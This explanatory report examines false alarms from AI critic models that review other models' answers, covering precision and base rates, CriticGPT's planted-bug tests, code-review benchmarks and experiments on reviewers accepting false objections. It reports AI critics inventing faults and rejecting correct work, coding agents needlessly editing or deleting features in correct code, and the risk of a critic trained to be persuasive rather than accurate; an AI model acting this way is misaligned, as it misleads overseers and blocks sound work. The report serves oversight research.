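# False alarms from AI critics and their effects on human reviewers

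## What AI critics do and what counts as a false alarm

An AI critic is a language model that reads a question and an answer, usually written by another model, and lists objections to the answer. The reviewer, the person who judges the answer, reads these objections alongside it. A good objection can stop the reviewer from approving a bad answer. But critics also object to faults that don't exist or that are too slight to matter to the verdict. These objections are false alarms. Some only waste time, while others mislead the reviewer or lead the reviewer to skip all objections, including correct ones.

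Reviewers' verdicts affect more than the answer under review because companies train models on them. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate a model's answers, and training pushes the model towards answers like those rated highly. Training doesn't correct faults that the raters miss, and it may even favour answers whose faults are hard to see. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) call people's limited ability to judge answers a fundamental limit on the method. They built CriticGPT, a critic for computer code, to address it.

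Raters often overlook errors. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people completed Python tasks with a coding agent, a system that writes and edits code. In some tasks, the agent's code contained a defect that the automatic checks did not catch, and the instructions warned participants that the checks covered only basic functions. Participants fixed 28 of 71 such defects. For 34 of the 43 they missed, they rated their confidence in the finished code at 4 or 5 out of 5. Displaying the agent's work more clearly may not be enough to solve this problem. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), a redesigned interface helped people find errors faster and made them more confident, but had no meaningful effect on accuracy.

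A critic offers more direct help because it names the suspected fault. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, tested this on summaries that people had deliberately written with a hard-to-spot flaw. Reviewers found the planted flaw 27% of the time alone and 45% of the time with a model's critiques. The researchers warned that a misleading critique of a good answer may look just like a good critique of a poor one.

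### Counting hits and false alarms

Suppose that a critic either flags an answer as faulty or stays silent, and that someone knows whether the answer is faulty. If the answer is faulty, a flag is a hit and silence is a miss. If the answer is sound, a flag is a false alarm and silence is a correct silence.

Recall and precision measure how well a critic does. Recall is the share of real faults that it reports. Precision, which alarm researchers call positive predictive value, is the share of its objections that are correct and worth raising. A critic can do well on one and badly on the other. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026) scored AI critics of scientific papers on both, using a model judge that they had checked against human experts. GPT-5.4 reached a precision of 94% but raised only 27% of the sound objections that human referees had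 made. Gemini 3.0 Pro raised 38% of them, at a precision of 53%.

Precision also depends on something outside the critic, the base rate, which is the share of answers under review that are really faulty. Write *b* for the base rate, *r* for the share of faulty answers that the critic flags and *f* for the share of sound answers that it flags. Of all answers, a fraction *r·b* are faulty and flagged, and a fraction *f·(1−b)* are sound and flagged. Precision is the first of these divided by the total:

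precision = *r·b* / (*r·b* + *f·(1−b)*)

Take a critic that flags 90% of faulty answers and 20% of sound ones, and give it 1,000 answers.

| | 30% of answers faulty | 5% of answers faulty |
|---|---|---|
| Hits | 270 | 45 |
| Misses | 30 | 5 |
| False alarms | 140 | 190 |
| Correct silences | 560 | 760 |
| Precision | 66% | 19% |

The critic is the same in both columns, but it looks less reliable when most of the answers are good, because there are more sound answers to flag by mistake and fewer faulty ones to catch. With these rates, false flags outnumber true ones when fewer than about 18% of the answers are faulty. To keep a precision of 66% when only 5% are faulty, the critic would have to flag about 2.5% of sound answers instead of 20%. So if the model that writes the answers improves and the critic does not, the critic will seem less reliable to reviewers because a larger share of its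 flags will be false.

Measured false-flag rates can be higher than 20%. Jin and Chen (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, gave five models more than 700 programming tasks, each with a correct and a buggy solution, and asked whether the code met the stated requirement. Claude 4.5 Sonnet rejected between 26% and 62% of the correct solutions, depending on the benchmark and the prompt, and accepted at most 7% of the buggy ones. (Jin and Chen call a wrongly rejected solution a "false negative"; this report calls it a false alarm.) In the setting with the fewest false alarms, Claude flagged 26% of correct solutions and 98% of buggy ones. Half of the solutions in the experiment were buggy, so the formula gives a precision of 79%. If 5% were buggy, it would give 16%. Newer models may well have lower false-flag rates, but a test set that is half faulty will still overstate the precision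 of any critic later used on mostly sound answers.

The formula counts answers, but critics usually write several objections to each one. A faulty answer can receive one correct objection and two invented ones. If a critic flags a faulty answer for the wrong reason, that is a hit when counting answers but a false alarm when counting objections. Any precision figure therefore needs a stated unit. Some critics must always object. The model that Saunders and colleagues trained, for example, had to write a critique even of a perfect answer, unless a separate score screened the answer out first. For a critic that always objects, *r* and *f* are both 1 and precision equals the base rate, so the reviewer learns nothing from the mere presence of an objection.

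### Invented, trivial and disputed objections

Kim and colleagues asked separately whether an objection is correct and whether it is worth raising. They had 45 scientists judge 2,960 individual criticisms that human referees and AI critics had made of 82 papers in *Nature* and its sister journals. The scientists first decided whether each criticism was correct, then rated how much it mattered, on a three-level scale, for only the correct ones.

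A hallucinated problem fails on correctness because the fault does not exist. Claude Opus 4.5 objected that a paper on future air quality in China made no correction for a known bias in climate models' pollution estimates. The expert replied with the line numbers where the paper makes the correction, including the equation. A reviewer can refute and discard this kind of objection by checking the answer or the source behind it, though that takes time in a long document.

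A nitpick is a true objection that is too minor to matter for the task, so checking the facts will not rule it out. One objection from GPT-5.2 was that a particle-physics paper from CERN did not document its analysis choices well enough for outsiders to reproduce the result. The expert agreed that the details were missing but called the objection irrelevant because CERN keeps such material internal and does not expect authors to publish it. The reviewer needs a standard of importance, set in advance if possible, to accept such an objection as true without changing the score.

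Competent people disagree about some objections. When two scientists independently judged 908 of the criticisms, they agreed on correctness in 86% of cases but on importance in only 60%. These figures are not directly comparable. Importance was rated on three levels, which leave more room for disagreement than a yes or no, and since most criticisms were correct, two judges who said "correct" nearly every time would agree by default. Gwet's AC1, which allows for chance agreement, still shows a wide gap (0.82 for correctness against 0.44 for importance), while Cohen's kappa, which also allows for it, puts both near 0.3. Kim and colleagues prefer AC1 because kappa behaves oddly when almost all cases fall into one class. On either measure, one expert's judgment is not enough to establish that a criticism is important. In McAleese and colleagues' study of code critiques, raters likewise agreed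 more often on whether a critique had caught a known bug than on whether it contained a nitpick.

When experts disagree about whether an objection is valid, scoring it as a false alarm means taking one side. Collecting more opinions and recording the disagreement is better than forcing a label. The reviewer may also need to know that the point is disputed.

The types of false alarm vary with the task. Of 260 comments by scientists on the weaknesses of the AI critics, 100 concerned ignorance of a field's norms or demands that were too harsh or out of scope, and 37 concerned material that the critic called missing but was in the paper. For code, Jin and Chen sorted 4,190 explanations that models gave for rejecting correct programs. The model claimed a logic error in 48% of them and invented a requirement in another 14%. Complaints about style or speed were rare, probably in part because the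 models only had to decide whether the code did what the task asked, whereas a referee's task is open-ended.

*Employing Eye Trackers to Reduce Nuisance Alarms* makes a similar distinction between false alarms, which signal an emergency that does not occur, and nuisance alarms, which annoy because they ignore the context. Under hospital standards, an alarm is actionable if staff should intervene within a set time to prevent or counteract a patient's decline. An alarm can report a patient's heart rate accurately without being actionable. Fewer than 23% of alarms in intensive care are actionable, according to *Developing a Scalable Annotation Method for Large Datasets*.

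### How reviewers respond to alarms

The terms for how people respond to alarms, and most of the evidence behind them, come from aviation, industry and medicine. Compliance means acting on an alarm, and reliance means acting as if all is well when the alarm is silent. A reviewer complies by lowering a score because the critic objected, and relies by approving an answer because the critic raised nothing. Neither is a mistake in itself. Drnec, Marathe and colleagues (2016), in *From Trust in Automation to Decision Neuroscience*, reserve "over-compliance" for accepting every suggestion without checking it, and "over-reliance" for taking silence as a reason to stop monitoring. *MDEF-AI*, a framework for evaluating clinical AI, argues that clinicians treat the absence of an alert as positive evidence that the patient is safe.

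*On the Relation Between Reliance and Compliance* (Wiczorek, Meyer and Guenzler, 2012) found that false alarms can reduce people's reliance on a system's all-clear signals as well as their compliance with its warnings. Sixty students searched blurred images for a target digit, and in some blocks a red cue (threat) or a green cue (no threat) came before each image. In two of the groups, the green cues were right 90% of the time. The group whose red cues were right 95% of the time also relied on the green cues, but the group whose red cues were right 75% of the time did not rely on the green cues at all. A two-second visual search is very different from judging an essay or a program, but if the result carries over, reviewers would also stop relying on a critic with many false alarms when it flags nothing.

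Automation bias is the tendency to follow automated advice even when other available evidence contradicts it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, traces the idea to research on aviation. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a study of hiring, quotes the formal definition, which covers two errors. People make an omission error when they miss a problem because the system missed it, and a commission error when they wrongly follow what the system recommends, such as by believing a hallucinated problem.

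Alarm fatigue is a reduced response to alarms after exposure to many of them, especially false or irrelevant ones. *Alarm fatigue in healthcare*, a scoping review, looked for a common definition and found none, though most of the publications it covered describe staff who hear too many alarms, become less sensitive to them, and respond late or inadequately. Alarms are so frequent partly because designers set thresholds low to miss as few emergencies as possible, as *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation* explains, and most of the resulting alarms are false.

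These responses suggest three distortions to test for with AI critics. The first is acceptance, in which the reviewer believes a false objection. The second is inattention, in which the reviewer stops weighing objections and so misses true ones. The third is an unfairly low rating, in which the reviewer scores a sound answer lower than it deserves. Acceptance often causes an unfairly low rating, but one can also occur without it. A reviewer can reject six objections one by one and still feel that an answer with six complaints against it cannot be very good, or can correctly judge a nitpick to be true but give it far too much weight.

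The same person can respond in more than one of these ways. A programmer might reject a false objection about a library she uses every day but accept one about a library she has never used. *The Effect of Informing Participants of the Response Bias* suggests that, in sonar, novices may mistake false alarms for hits more easily than trained operators do. A reviewer may also accept objections in the morning but stop paying attention to them later in the day, once enough have turned out to be false.

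Inattention is hard to diagnose because dismissing an objection is often correct. With the critic in the table and 5% of answers faulty, a reviewer who dismissed all 235 flags unread would be right 190 times. That reviewer would also pass 45 of the 50 faulty answers, all of which the critic had flagged and a careful reader might have caught. Drnec and colleagues stress that compliance and reliance describe behaviour and don't imply a particular cause, so we cannot use a count of dismissals to distinguish a tired reviewer from one who checked each objection and found it baseless.

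Reviewers' errors can cancel out in an average rating. For example, a reviewer might rate ten sound answers too low after believing false objections, and ten faulty answers too high after skipping true ones. If the errors are of equal size, the average does not change, even though all twenty ratings are wrong. To detect this, an experiment has to use answers whose real faults are known, and record what the reviewer did with each objection as well as the final score.

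## Measuring how often a critic is wrong

To count false alarms, someone first has to decide which objections are false. Sometimes a quick check is enough. If the objection is that a function crashes on an empty list, a programmer can run it on one. Other objections are too vague to test. For instance, one objection from CriticGPT was that opening a file in read mode could create vulnerabilities, but it didn't name any. The person checking may also know too little about the subject to judge the objection.

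### Planting bugs on purpose

McAleese and colleagues' 2024 test of CriticGPT is still a useful model. They paid contractors to insert a subtle bug into code that ChatGPT had written, then describe the bug as if they had just caught it in a code review. To keep the bugs from being too easy to find, the contractors ran an existing critic on the edited code and checked that it missed the bug in at least one of three attempts. The researchers did not strictly enforce this rule, but they found that it made the bugs noticeably harder to find, both for critics and for themselves.

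Raters then judged critiques of the edited code. They saw four critiques of the same program side by side, without knowing which came from a person and which from a model, and they had the description of the planted bug in front of them. For each critique, they answered these questions on a scale from 1 to 7:

- Did it point out the known bug?
- Did it miss any clear and severe problems?
- Did it contain at least one nitpick?
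- Did it contain at least one "fake problem" (a hallucinated bug)?
- How concise was it?
- How good was it compared with the others?

On the questions about nitpicks and fake problems, 1 meant no, 4 meant unsure and 7 meant yes. A high score therefore means the rater was confident that the critique contained at least one such objection, not that it contained many.

In OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024), the contractor who planted a bug rated the critiques of it during training data collection, since that person could easily tell when a critique had caught it. These contractors also rated their own bug descriptions alongside the models' critiques, and usually scored their own too generously. In the final evaluation, nobody rated a critique they had written.

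Two raters comparing the same pair of critiques also agreed much more often about which was better when they had a description of a planted bug. The description gives both raters the same fact to check the critiques against. Without it, they often disagreed, since each rater has to find the program's faults alone, and one who overlooks the serious fault may well prefer a critique that overlooks it too. Critics that McAleese and colleagues trained without planted bugs did much worse, and the researchers suspect that inconsistent ratings were the reason.

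However, a planted bug only helps raters identify hits. If a critique names the planted bug and raises two other objections, the rater has to investigate each of those objections, because ChatGPT's code may already have had bugs before the contractor planted one. The method therefore measures recall, at least for planted bugs, more reliably than it measures false alarms.

Planted bugs also differ from natural bugs, the ones that models produce by themselves. McAleese and colleagues compared planted bugs with natural ones that earlier raters had noticed in ChatGPT's answers, and found that the planted bugs were more severe on average and harder for people to catch. Part of this gap exists because a person had already spotted every natural bug in the comparison. Natural bugs that nobody notices, which a critic would be most useful for catching, appear in neither set. CriticGPT learned mostly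 from planted bugs, so one version tended not to mention kinds of error that were rare among them.

An edit may also leave traces that let a critic spot the tampering without understanding the fault. To test for this, the researchers trained models to tell edited code from unedited code. Small models struggled, which suggests that the edits had no obvious giveaway.

### Longer critiques and spurious claims

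People working alone wrote critiques with far fewer hallucinated bugs and nitpicks than ChatGPT or CriticGPT did. ChatGPT produced the most. CriticGPT produced substantially fewer, though McAleese and colleagues still called its rate "quite high". People working with CriticGPT produced more than people alone but fewer than CriticGPT alone.

Length explains some of this. Longer critiques, with more claims, were more likely to catch the bug but also more likely to include a hallucinated bug or a nitpick. People working alone made fewer comments than people working with a model, so they had fewer chances to be wrong. They also caught fewer of the planted bugs than the models did.

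Raters recorded only whether a critique had at least one spurious objection, which may exaggerate the effect of length. Suppose each objection independently has a 20% chance of being spurious. A critique with two objections has a 36% chance of containing at least one spurious objection (1 − 0.8²), and a critique with four has a 59% chance (1 − 0.8⁴), but precision per objection is 80% in both cases. So the rise in spurious claims doesn't show that the extra objections in a long critique are worse than the first few. Testing that would require raters to label each objection separately, as Kim and colleagues did for reviews of scientific papers.

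McAleese and colleagues combine nitpicks with fake problems when they plot how completeness trades off against spurious claims, although raters answered separate questions about the two and one comparison in the paper shows hallucinated bugs on their own. In the combined measure, a complaint about a variable name counts the same as an invented security hole. These probably affect reviewers differently. A reviewer who believes in the security hole may reject a sound program, while a complaint about a variable name is more likely to waste a minute or lower the program's score by a point. Readers can't tell from the combined measure which kind of objection grows faster as critiques get longer, or which does more harm.

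### Judging objections beyond the known bug

A test can use natural bugs rather than planted ones if someone has since confirmed them. *CR-Bench-v2* (Pereira, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) collected 174 pull requests (proposed changes to a shared body of code) that had each introduced a bug. Developers later fixed these bugs, which shows that they were real.

Pereira and colleagues also assessed comments that raised issues other than the known bug. A judge model labeled each comment as identifying the known bug, making another valid suggestion, or being noise. From these labels they calculated a detection rate, the share of pull requests in which at least one comment identified the known bug, and a usefulness rate, the share of all comments that were not noise. Google's Gemini Code Assist had a usefulness rate of 78% but detected only 8% of the known bugs, while the best systems in the test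 detected about a third.

The 78% usefulness rate probably overstates the critic's precision, because the judging was lenient. Suggestions about style counted as valid, so many nitpicks would pass. The judge was also told to choose "noise" only for comments that were really annoying or unhelpful, and to call the rest valid.

The rate also depended on the judge. Of the three judge models that scored the same comments, GPT-5.4 gave all nine systems their highest usefulness rates and DeepSeek V4 Flash gave all nine their lowest. Human judgments were not much more consistent. When three expert developers labelled 60 comments from one system, agreement between pairs of them ranged from 0.48 to 0.75. Pereira and colleagues therefore trust comparisons between critics under the same judge more than absolute scores. That seems right to me for false-alarm rates in general, since a strict judge and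 a lenient one can give the same critic very different rates.

### Why a test needs sound answers

All the code in McAleese and colleagues' evaluation had a known bug, and so did every pull request in CR-Bench-v2. A test set like this can't show how often a critic objects to good work. A critic that rejected every answer would get a perfect score for rejecting faulty ones.

Even recent models can perform poorly on correct code. *Fixed or Deleted?* (2026) gave coding agents five correct pull requests to review and fix. Each model made 25 attempts. Claude Haiku 4.5 made unnecessary edits in 16 of them and Claude Sonnet 5.5 in all 25. Claude Fable 5.1 made unnecessary edits in 20 and deleted the new feature in the other 5. With an external checker, which found nothing to fix, the agents left the code alone every time. Five pull requests are a small sample, and the instruction to fix the code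 may have encouraged the edits, but a test that used only defective code would have missed the problem.

*FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) presents a collection of sound and flawed solutions in medicine, mathematics, science, law, programming and the constructed language Lojban. Experts checked the solutions and recorded the error in most of the flawed ones. One part has 191 graduate-level science questions, each with a sound solution and a flawed one. Experts reworked most of these flawed solutions to make the errors subtle enough to fool a non-expert.

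The researchers asked five models whether each solution was correct and, if not, where it went wrong. Their tables treat "correct" as the positive class, so the share of correct solutions that a model wrongly rejected is 1 minus the reported recall. The models date from early 2025 or before, so the results are more useful for illustrating the method than for judging current critics.

| Model | Flawed solutions rejected | Flawed solutions where the model named the recorded error | Sound solutions wrongly rejected |
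|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 96% | 53% | 62% |
| o3-mini | 96% | 62% | 45% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 92% | 65% | 42% |
| GPT-4o | 75% | 41% | 34% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 68% | 31% | 46% |

Judged only on flawed solutions, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o3-mini look equally good at recognizing that something is wrong, but Claude also rejected 62% of sound solutions and o3-mini rejected 45%. A false-alarm rate measured on one subject may not apply to another. On short programs, o3-mini wrongly rejected only about 4% of sound solutions.

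The middle column shows how often a model rejected a flawed solution for the right reason. Claude 3.5 Sonnet rejected 96% of the flawed solutions but named the recorded error in only 53%. Some of its other objections were probably false alarms, even though the solutions were flawed. Others may have described the same error differently or pointed to a different step. Even a model that could compare the flawed solution with the correct one matched the recorded error only 74% of the time.

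Expert labels take a lot of work, and they still leave some cases unsettled. For the programming problems, two annotators judged each program, and an annotator who called a program wrong had to supply an input on which it failed. A computer scientist settled the 32 cases where the annotators disagreed with each other or with the original label. Clinicians spent a median of 29 minutes on each medical question, yet in 97 of 319 cases neither of the two clinicians chose the answer in the official key. Recchia and colleagues left those 97 out of their results, along with individual sentences in law, surgery and Lojban where only one expert saw a problem. These exclusions make the labels more trustworthy, but they also remove disputed cases, where reviewers may find a critic's objections hardest to judge. A critic's false-alarm rate on the remaining cases may be lower than in ordinary use.

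### Measures from everyday use

Once a critic is in everyday use, nobody has a list of the real faults, so companies often look at how people respond to its comments. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) describes a code reviewer that OpenAI runs on its own pull requests and offers to outside developers. Inside OpenAI, authors changed their code after 52.7% of its comments. Over 80% of the reactions left on its comments were positive.

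These figures show that many developers found the comments worth acting on, but not how many comments were correct. An author may change a line because a false objection sounded convincing, or because a harmless edit is quicker than arguing. The author may also pass the comment to a coding agent. Trębacz and colleagues note that authors often made their changes with help from Codex, OpenAI's agent, and *Fixed or Deleted?* found that agents told to fix code will often edit code that has nothing wrong with it. An author may also ignore a correct comment because the fault is minor, the deadline is close or the fix belongs in a later change.

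A little algebra shows how much this matters. Let *a* be the share of all comments that lead to a change, *t* the share of correct and worthwhile comments that do, and *u* the share of false alarms that do. Then:

precision = (*a* − *u*) / (*t* − *u*)

OpenAI's figure gives *a* = 52.7%. The values of *t* and *u* below are invented, but none of them is absurd.

| Good comments that lead to a change (*t*) | False alarms that lead to a change (*u*) | Precision |
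|---|---|---|
| 70% | 10% | 71% |
| 90% | 10% | 53% |
| 90% | 40% | 25% |

A critic that is usually right can have the same response rate as one that is usually wrong. The rate also rises when authors believe more false objections, so a company that trained its critic to raise the rate could end up with a more persuasive critic rather than a more accurate one.

Comparisons between response rates have the same weakness. Developers changed the code after 46% of the critic's comments on pull requests written entirely by Codex, compared with 53% on pull requests written by people. The critic may have been slightly less accurate on Codex's code, or the people responsible for that code may have handled comments differently. *From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality* (Chowdhury, Banik and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier analysis in which developers addressed about 60% of comments from people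 but only 0.9% to 19.2% of those from review agents. If developers leave about 40% of human comments unaddressed, an unaddressed comment is weak evidence of a false alarm.

Reactions and complaints are even weaker evidence, because most people who find a comment useless can ignore it. *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* reports that Anthropic's engineers marked less than 1% of the findings from its AI code reviewer as incorrect. The reviewer averages 7.5 findings on large pull requests, and an engineer who disagrees with two of them may not bother to mark either. That figure is better read as a minimum for the share of findings that engineers thought were wrong.

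Chowdhury and colleagues tried to measure the quality of the comments directly. They studied pull requests by AI agents on GitHub and examined 98 that only automated reviewers had commented on and that developers had closed without merging. They counted a comment as signal if it contained keywords for serious problems, such as crashes and security holes, or for important ones, such as slow performance and code that is hard to maintain, and they counted all other comments as noise. In 59 of the 98 pull requests, at most 30% of the comments were signal, and 12 of the 13 automated reviewers averaged below 60% signal.

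This ratio measures what a comment is about more than whether it is true. A comment about a security hole that doesn't exist can count as signal, and a correct comment about a wrong calculation can count as noise if it lacks the keywords. The researchers checked the keyword matches by hand, which should remove irrelevant ones, but they didn't check each claim against the code. They also conclude that noisy comments contributed to developers abandoning the pull requests. The data can't support that, because they calculated the ratio only for abandoned pull requests and had no merged ones for comparison. Still, the study gives some reason to doubt that a typical comment from these tools raises a serious problem.

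It is more informative to have experts judge the comments themselves. OpenAI's *Introducing upgrades to Codex* (2025) describes asking experienced engineers to rate review comments on recent changes to popular open-source projects for correctness and importance. This needs no planted bugs, and it separates hallucinated problems from nitpicks. It can also assess objections that nobody has raised before, which a test based on known issues can't do. Trębacz and colleagues acknowledge this limitation in one of their own tests. The engineers' ratings are still opinions, and people from outside a project may not know its conventions, so at least two should rate each comment independently. If a company did this for a few hundred comments from its own critic, it could also check how often authors had changed their code after correct comments and after false ones. It could then replace the invented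 values of *t* and *u* with measured ones.

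## Testing whether reviewers accept false objections

The CriticGPT study offers some direct evidence of what people do with a critic's false objections. In one part, McAleese and colleagues gave contractors a review form that already contained CriticGPT's critique of a program. The contractors often kept its comments unchanged or deleted them, and less often reworded them or added their own. Their final critiques had more false alarms than those of people working alone but fewer than CriticGPT's own, so they had removed some and let others through.

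Deleting comments at random would also lower the rate, so the lower rate alone doesn't prove that the contractors could tell good comments from bad ones. In the earlier example of four objections, each with a 20% chance of being spurious, deleting any one of them cuts the chance of at least one spurious objection from 59% to 49%. But random deletion would also remove correct comments, and the joint critiques caught about as many bugs as CriticGPT's did. They also had fewer spurious claims than CriticGPT's own critiques at the same level of completeness, even when the researchers adjusted the length of CriticGPT's critiques. The contractors must therefore have deleted false objections more often than correct ones.

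The results don't show what share of CriticGPT's false objections the contractors kept, because raters judged each critique as a whole. The contractors were also well placed to check the objections. They had a median of five years' experience with Python, could run the code and consult manuals, and typically spent around 50 minutes on a critique. Reviewers with less time or skill might accept more false objections. The task's design may have mattered too, since keeping a comment took no effort.

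### Code review with a ready-made list

Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, followed individual issues from the critic's list into the reviewer's final report. They planted 48 issues in 12 small Java and Python programs. Most of the issues concerned structure, documentation or performance, and the rest were errors in what the program did. Twenty-nine developers then completed 72 reviews, 24 in each of these conditions:

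- **No help:** the developer reviewed the program from scratch.
- **ChatGPT's review:** the developer started from a review by GPT-4, and could edit or delete any of it.
- **Complete list:** the developer started from a review that named every planted issue and nothing else. The researchers wrote it, had ChatGPT rephrase it, and told developers that it was automatic.

| Average per review, unless stated | No help | ChatGPT's review | Complete list |
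|---|---|---|---|
| Issues supplied | none | 8.8 | 4.0 |
| Supplied issues that the developer kept | none | 7.1 | 4.0 |
| Issues in the final review | 7.7 | 11.8 | 9.6 |
| Planted issues in the final review | median 50% | median 50% | usually 100% |
| Different lines with a comment, all 24 reviews together | 484 | 371 | 407 |
| Time | 42 minutes | 56 minutes | 57 minutes |

Developers kept about four fifths of the issues that ChatGPT supplied. Tufano and colleagues also give the average share as 89%, probably because they averaged the shares from each review. Neither figure measures how often developers accept false alarms, because nobody labelled each of ChatGPT's issues as true or false, and many of them were true. The developers may have dropped exactly the false ones, or they may have kept several false ones and dropped some good ones.

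Developers given the complete list, in which every issue was real, kept practically all of them, so they did not delete comments just to look independent. They dropped a fifth of ChatGPT's issues, which suggests they were judging the content. But ChatGPT's lists were more than twice as long and its issues were less serious, so the developers may have been removing minor issues rather than recognizing made-up ones. Two outside developers rated severity from 1 to 3. The planted issues averaged 2.2, other issues that people found without help averaged 1.8, and ChatGPT's other issues averaged 1.6. One ChatGPT comment that both rated as minor called a method's logic sound but suggested adding explanatory comments to code that was already fairly clear. In another program, ChatGPT missed that a conversion to hexadecimal used base 8 instead of base 16.

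The experiment also found that developers who started from ChatGPT's reviews added little to them, a problem separate from believing false objections. The reviews already named 42% of the planted issues on average, yet these developers finished with a median of 50%, the same as developers who started from nothing. Excluding the issues they kept from ChatGPT, they contributed about 4.7 issues of their own, compared with 7.7 for developers without help. Part of that gap is harmless, because nobody needs to report an issue that is already on the list. But the developers also looked in fewer places. On the Java version of a number converter, three developers without help raised eight issues on lines that neither of the other two had commented on, while three developers with ChatGPT's review raised only three such issues.

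Taken together, the reviews written with ChatGPT's help covered fewer lines than those written without it, because developers who started from the same list commented on the same parts of the program. A single review with ChatGPT's help did not clearly cover fewer lines than a single review without it. People often collect several reviews of one answer so that one reviewer will catch what another misses. If the reviewers all read the same critique first, a second reviewer adds less, and they may all miss a fault that it leaves out. A false alarm could make this worse by drawing all of them to a part of the answer where nothing is wrong, though Tufano and colleagues did not test that separately.

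Neither the differences in time nor those in confidence were statistically significant. Confidence averaged 3.5 out of 5 without help, 3.7 with ChatGPT's review and 3.8 with the complete list. With 24 reviews per condition, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect, as Tufano and colleagues acknowledge. GPT-4 is also far behind current critics. A critic that finds more of the serious faults would give reviewers a better starting point, but it might also give them more reason to stop looking for faults themselves.

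Newer work on code review hasn't settled how often reviewers accept false objections. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026), a benchmark for review agents, still cites the experiment by Tufano and colleagues as its controlled evidence on over-trust. It also cites an industrial study of 4,335 pull requests, in which developers acted on many automated comments but also complained of faulty, unnecessary and irrelevant ones. In *Evaluating the Impact of Explainable AI on Trust in AI-Assisted Code Review*, Gao, Muñoz Barón and colleagues (2026) showed 34 participants nine real pull requests with an AI's advice to accept or reject each one. Participants followed the advice 89% of the time when they also saw the AI's review comments. They followed it less often when they saw the advice alone, or when the comments came with explanations attached to particular lines of code. These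 rates don't separate good advice from bad, so even a perfect reviewer would follow the advice 89% of the time if the AI was right that often.

### Experiments with known false alarms

To measure acceptance properly, an experimenter needs objections that are known to be false, and a comparison with people who judge the same answers without them. The comparison is necessary because some people would make the same mistake unaided. Let *e₀* be the share of judgments that are wrong without the false objection and *e₁* the share that are wrong with it. If the false objection never accidentally puts anyone right, then:

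share of otherwise correct judgments that it overturns = (*e₁* − *e₀*) / (1 − *e₀*)

In *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment*, DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2023) showed 2,159 people in the United States 40 political headlines, half of them true. Some participants saw only the headlines, while others saw a fact check by ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) under each one. ChatGPT wrongly called 4 of the 20 true headlines false. The share of people who believed those four headlines was 12.75 percentage points lower with the fact check than without it.

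ChatGPT called 22 of these headlines false and 18 of them were, which is a precision of 82% by this report's way of counting objections. Its fact checks still did not improve people's ability to tell true headlines from false ones. Fact checks written by people did, mostly by making readers more willing to believe true headlines. ChatGPT could seldom do that, because it confirmed only 3 of the 20 true headlines and was unsure about 13. The result for the four true headlines that ChatGPT called false covers only those four, and it comes from an analysis that the researchers had not planned in advance. The readers were also members of the public with no particular reason to check anything, and an expert whose job is to review answers might be harder to persuade.

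The best experiments on experts come from another field, radiology, where the AI usually produces a label or a mark on an image rather than a written argument. In *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists*, Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues (2023) asked six radiologists to read the same 90 chest X-rays in four sessions at least a month apart and decide whether each patient needed a follow-up CT scan. Half of the patients had lung cancer. In three of the sessions, the radiologists also saw results that they believed came from an AI program, but the researchers had chosen them. They made 78 results correct, marked 8 healthy patients as abnormal and marked 4 patients with cancer as normal.

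The three sessions with AI differed in presentation. In one, the researchers said that the AI's results would not stay on record. In the other two, they said that the results would be saved, and in one of those a box also marked the suspicious region. The analysis left out one radiologist, who had suspected the real purpose. The other five made these errors on the twelve cases with false results:

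| Condition | Unneeded follow-up for healthy patients whom the AI called abnormal | No follow-up for cancer patients whom the AI called normal |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 51.4% | 2.7% |
| AI result saved, no box | 86.0% | 33.0% |
| AI result deleted, no box | 80.5% | 26.7% |
| AI result saved, with box | 80.5% | 20.7% |

The healthy patients' X-rays were hard to read. Even without AI, radiologists wrongly asked for a follow-up in about half of the readings, so the 86.0% overstates how often they accepted a false alarm. By the formula, false alarms overturned about 71% of the readings that would otherwise have been correct when the AI's result was saved without a box, and about 60% in each of the other two AI conditions. These figures are rough because five radiologists reading eight X-rays make only 40 readings per condition, and the 95% confidence interval for the error rate without AI runs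 from 19% to 82%. The session without AI also always came first, which may have affected the comparison.

By the same calculation, a false all-clear overturned at most 31% of correct readings. The radiologists may have given in to false alarms more easily because an unnecessary scan does less harm than a missed cancer. They may also have been reluctant to go on record against the AI. They made slightly more unneeded referrals when they thought the AI's result would be saved rather than deleted, and Bernstein and colleagues suggest that agreeing feels safer if a lawyer might later read the file. A reviewer of AI answers could act on an objection for similar reasons without believing it, for instance if a manager can see which objections they dismissed.

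A larger experiment produced more striking results, but they are harder to interpret. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023), 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. A supposed AI system suggested a rating for each. Its first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust it, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

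| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Every mammogram came with a suggestion, so the table does not compare readings with and without AI. Correct suggestions probably raised the scores in the middle column, so the gap between the columns overstates the harm from wrong ones. Some wrong suggestions were too high and others too low, and only the high ones resemble false alarms. Inexperienced radiologists followed the high ones most, scoring 4.0 on the researchers' measure of bias, against 2.4 for the moderately experienced and 1.2 for the very experienced. *Augmentation or erosion?* adds that real systems make far fewer errors than 12 in 40 and that no patient's care depended on these ratings, so the experiment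 shows that radiologists can be swayed, but not how often this happens in a clinic.

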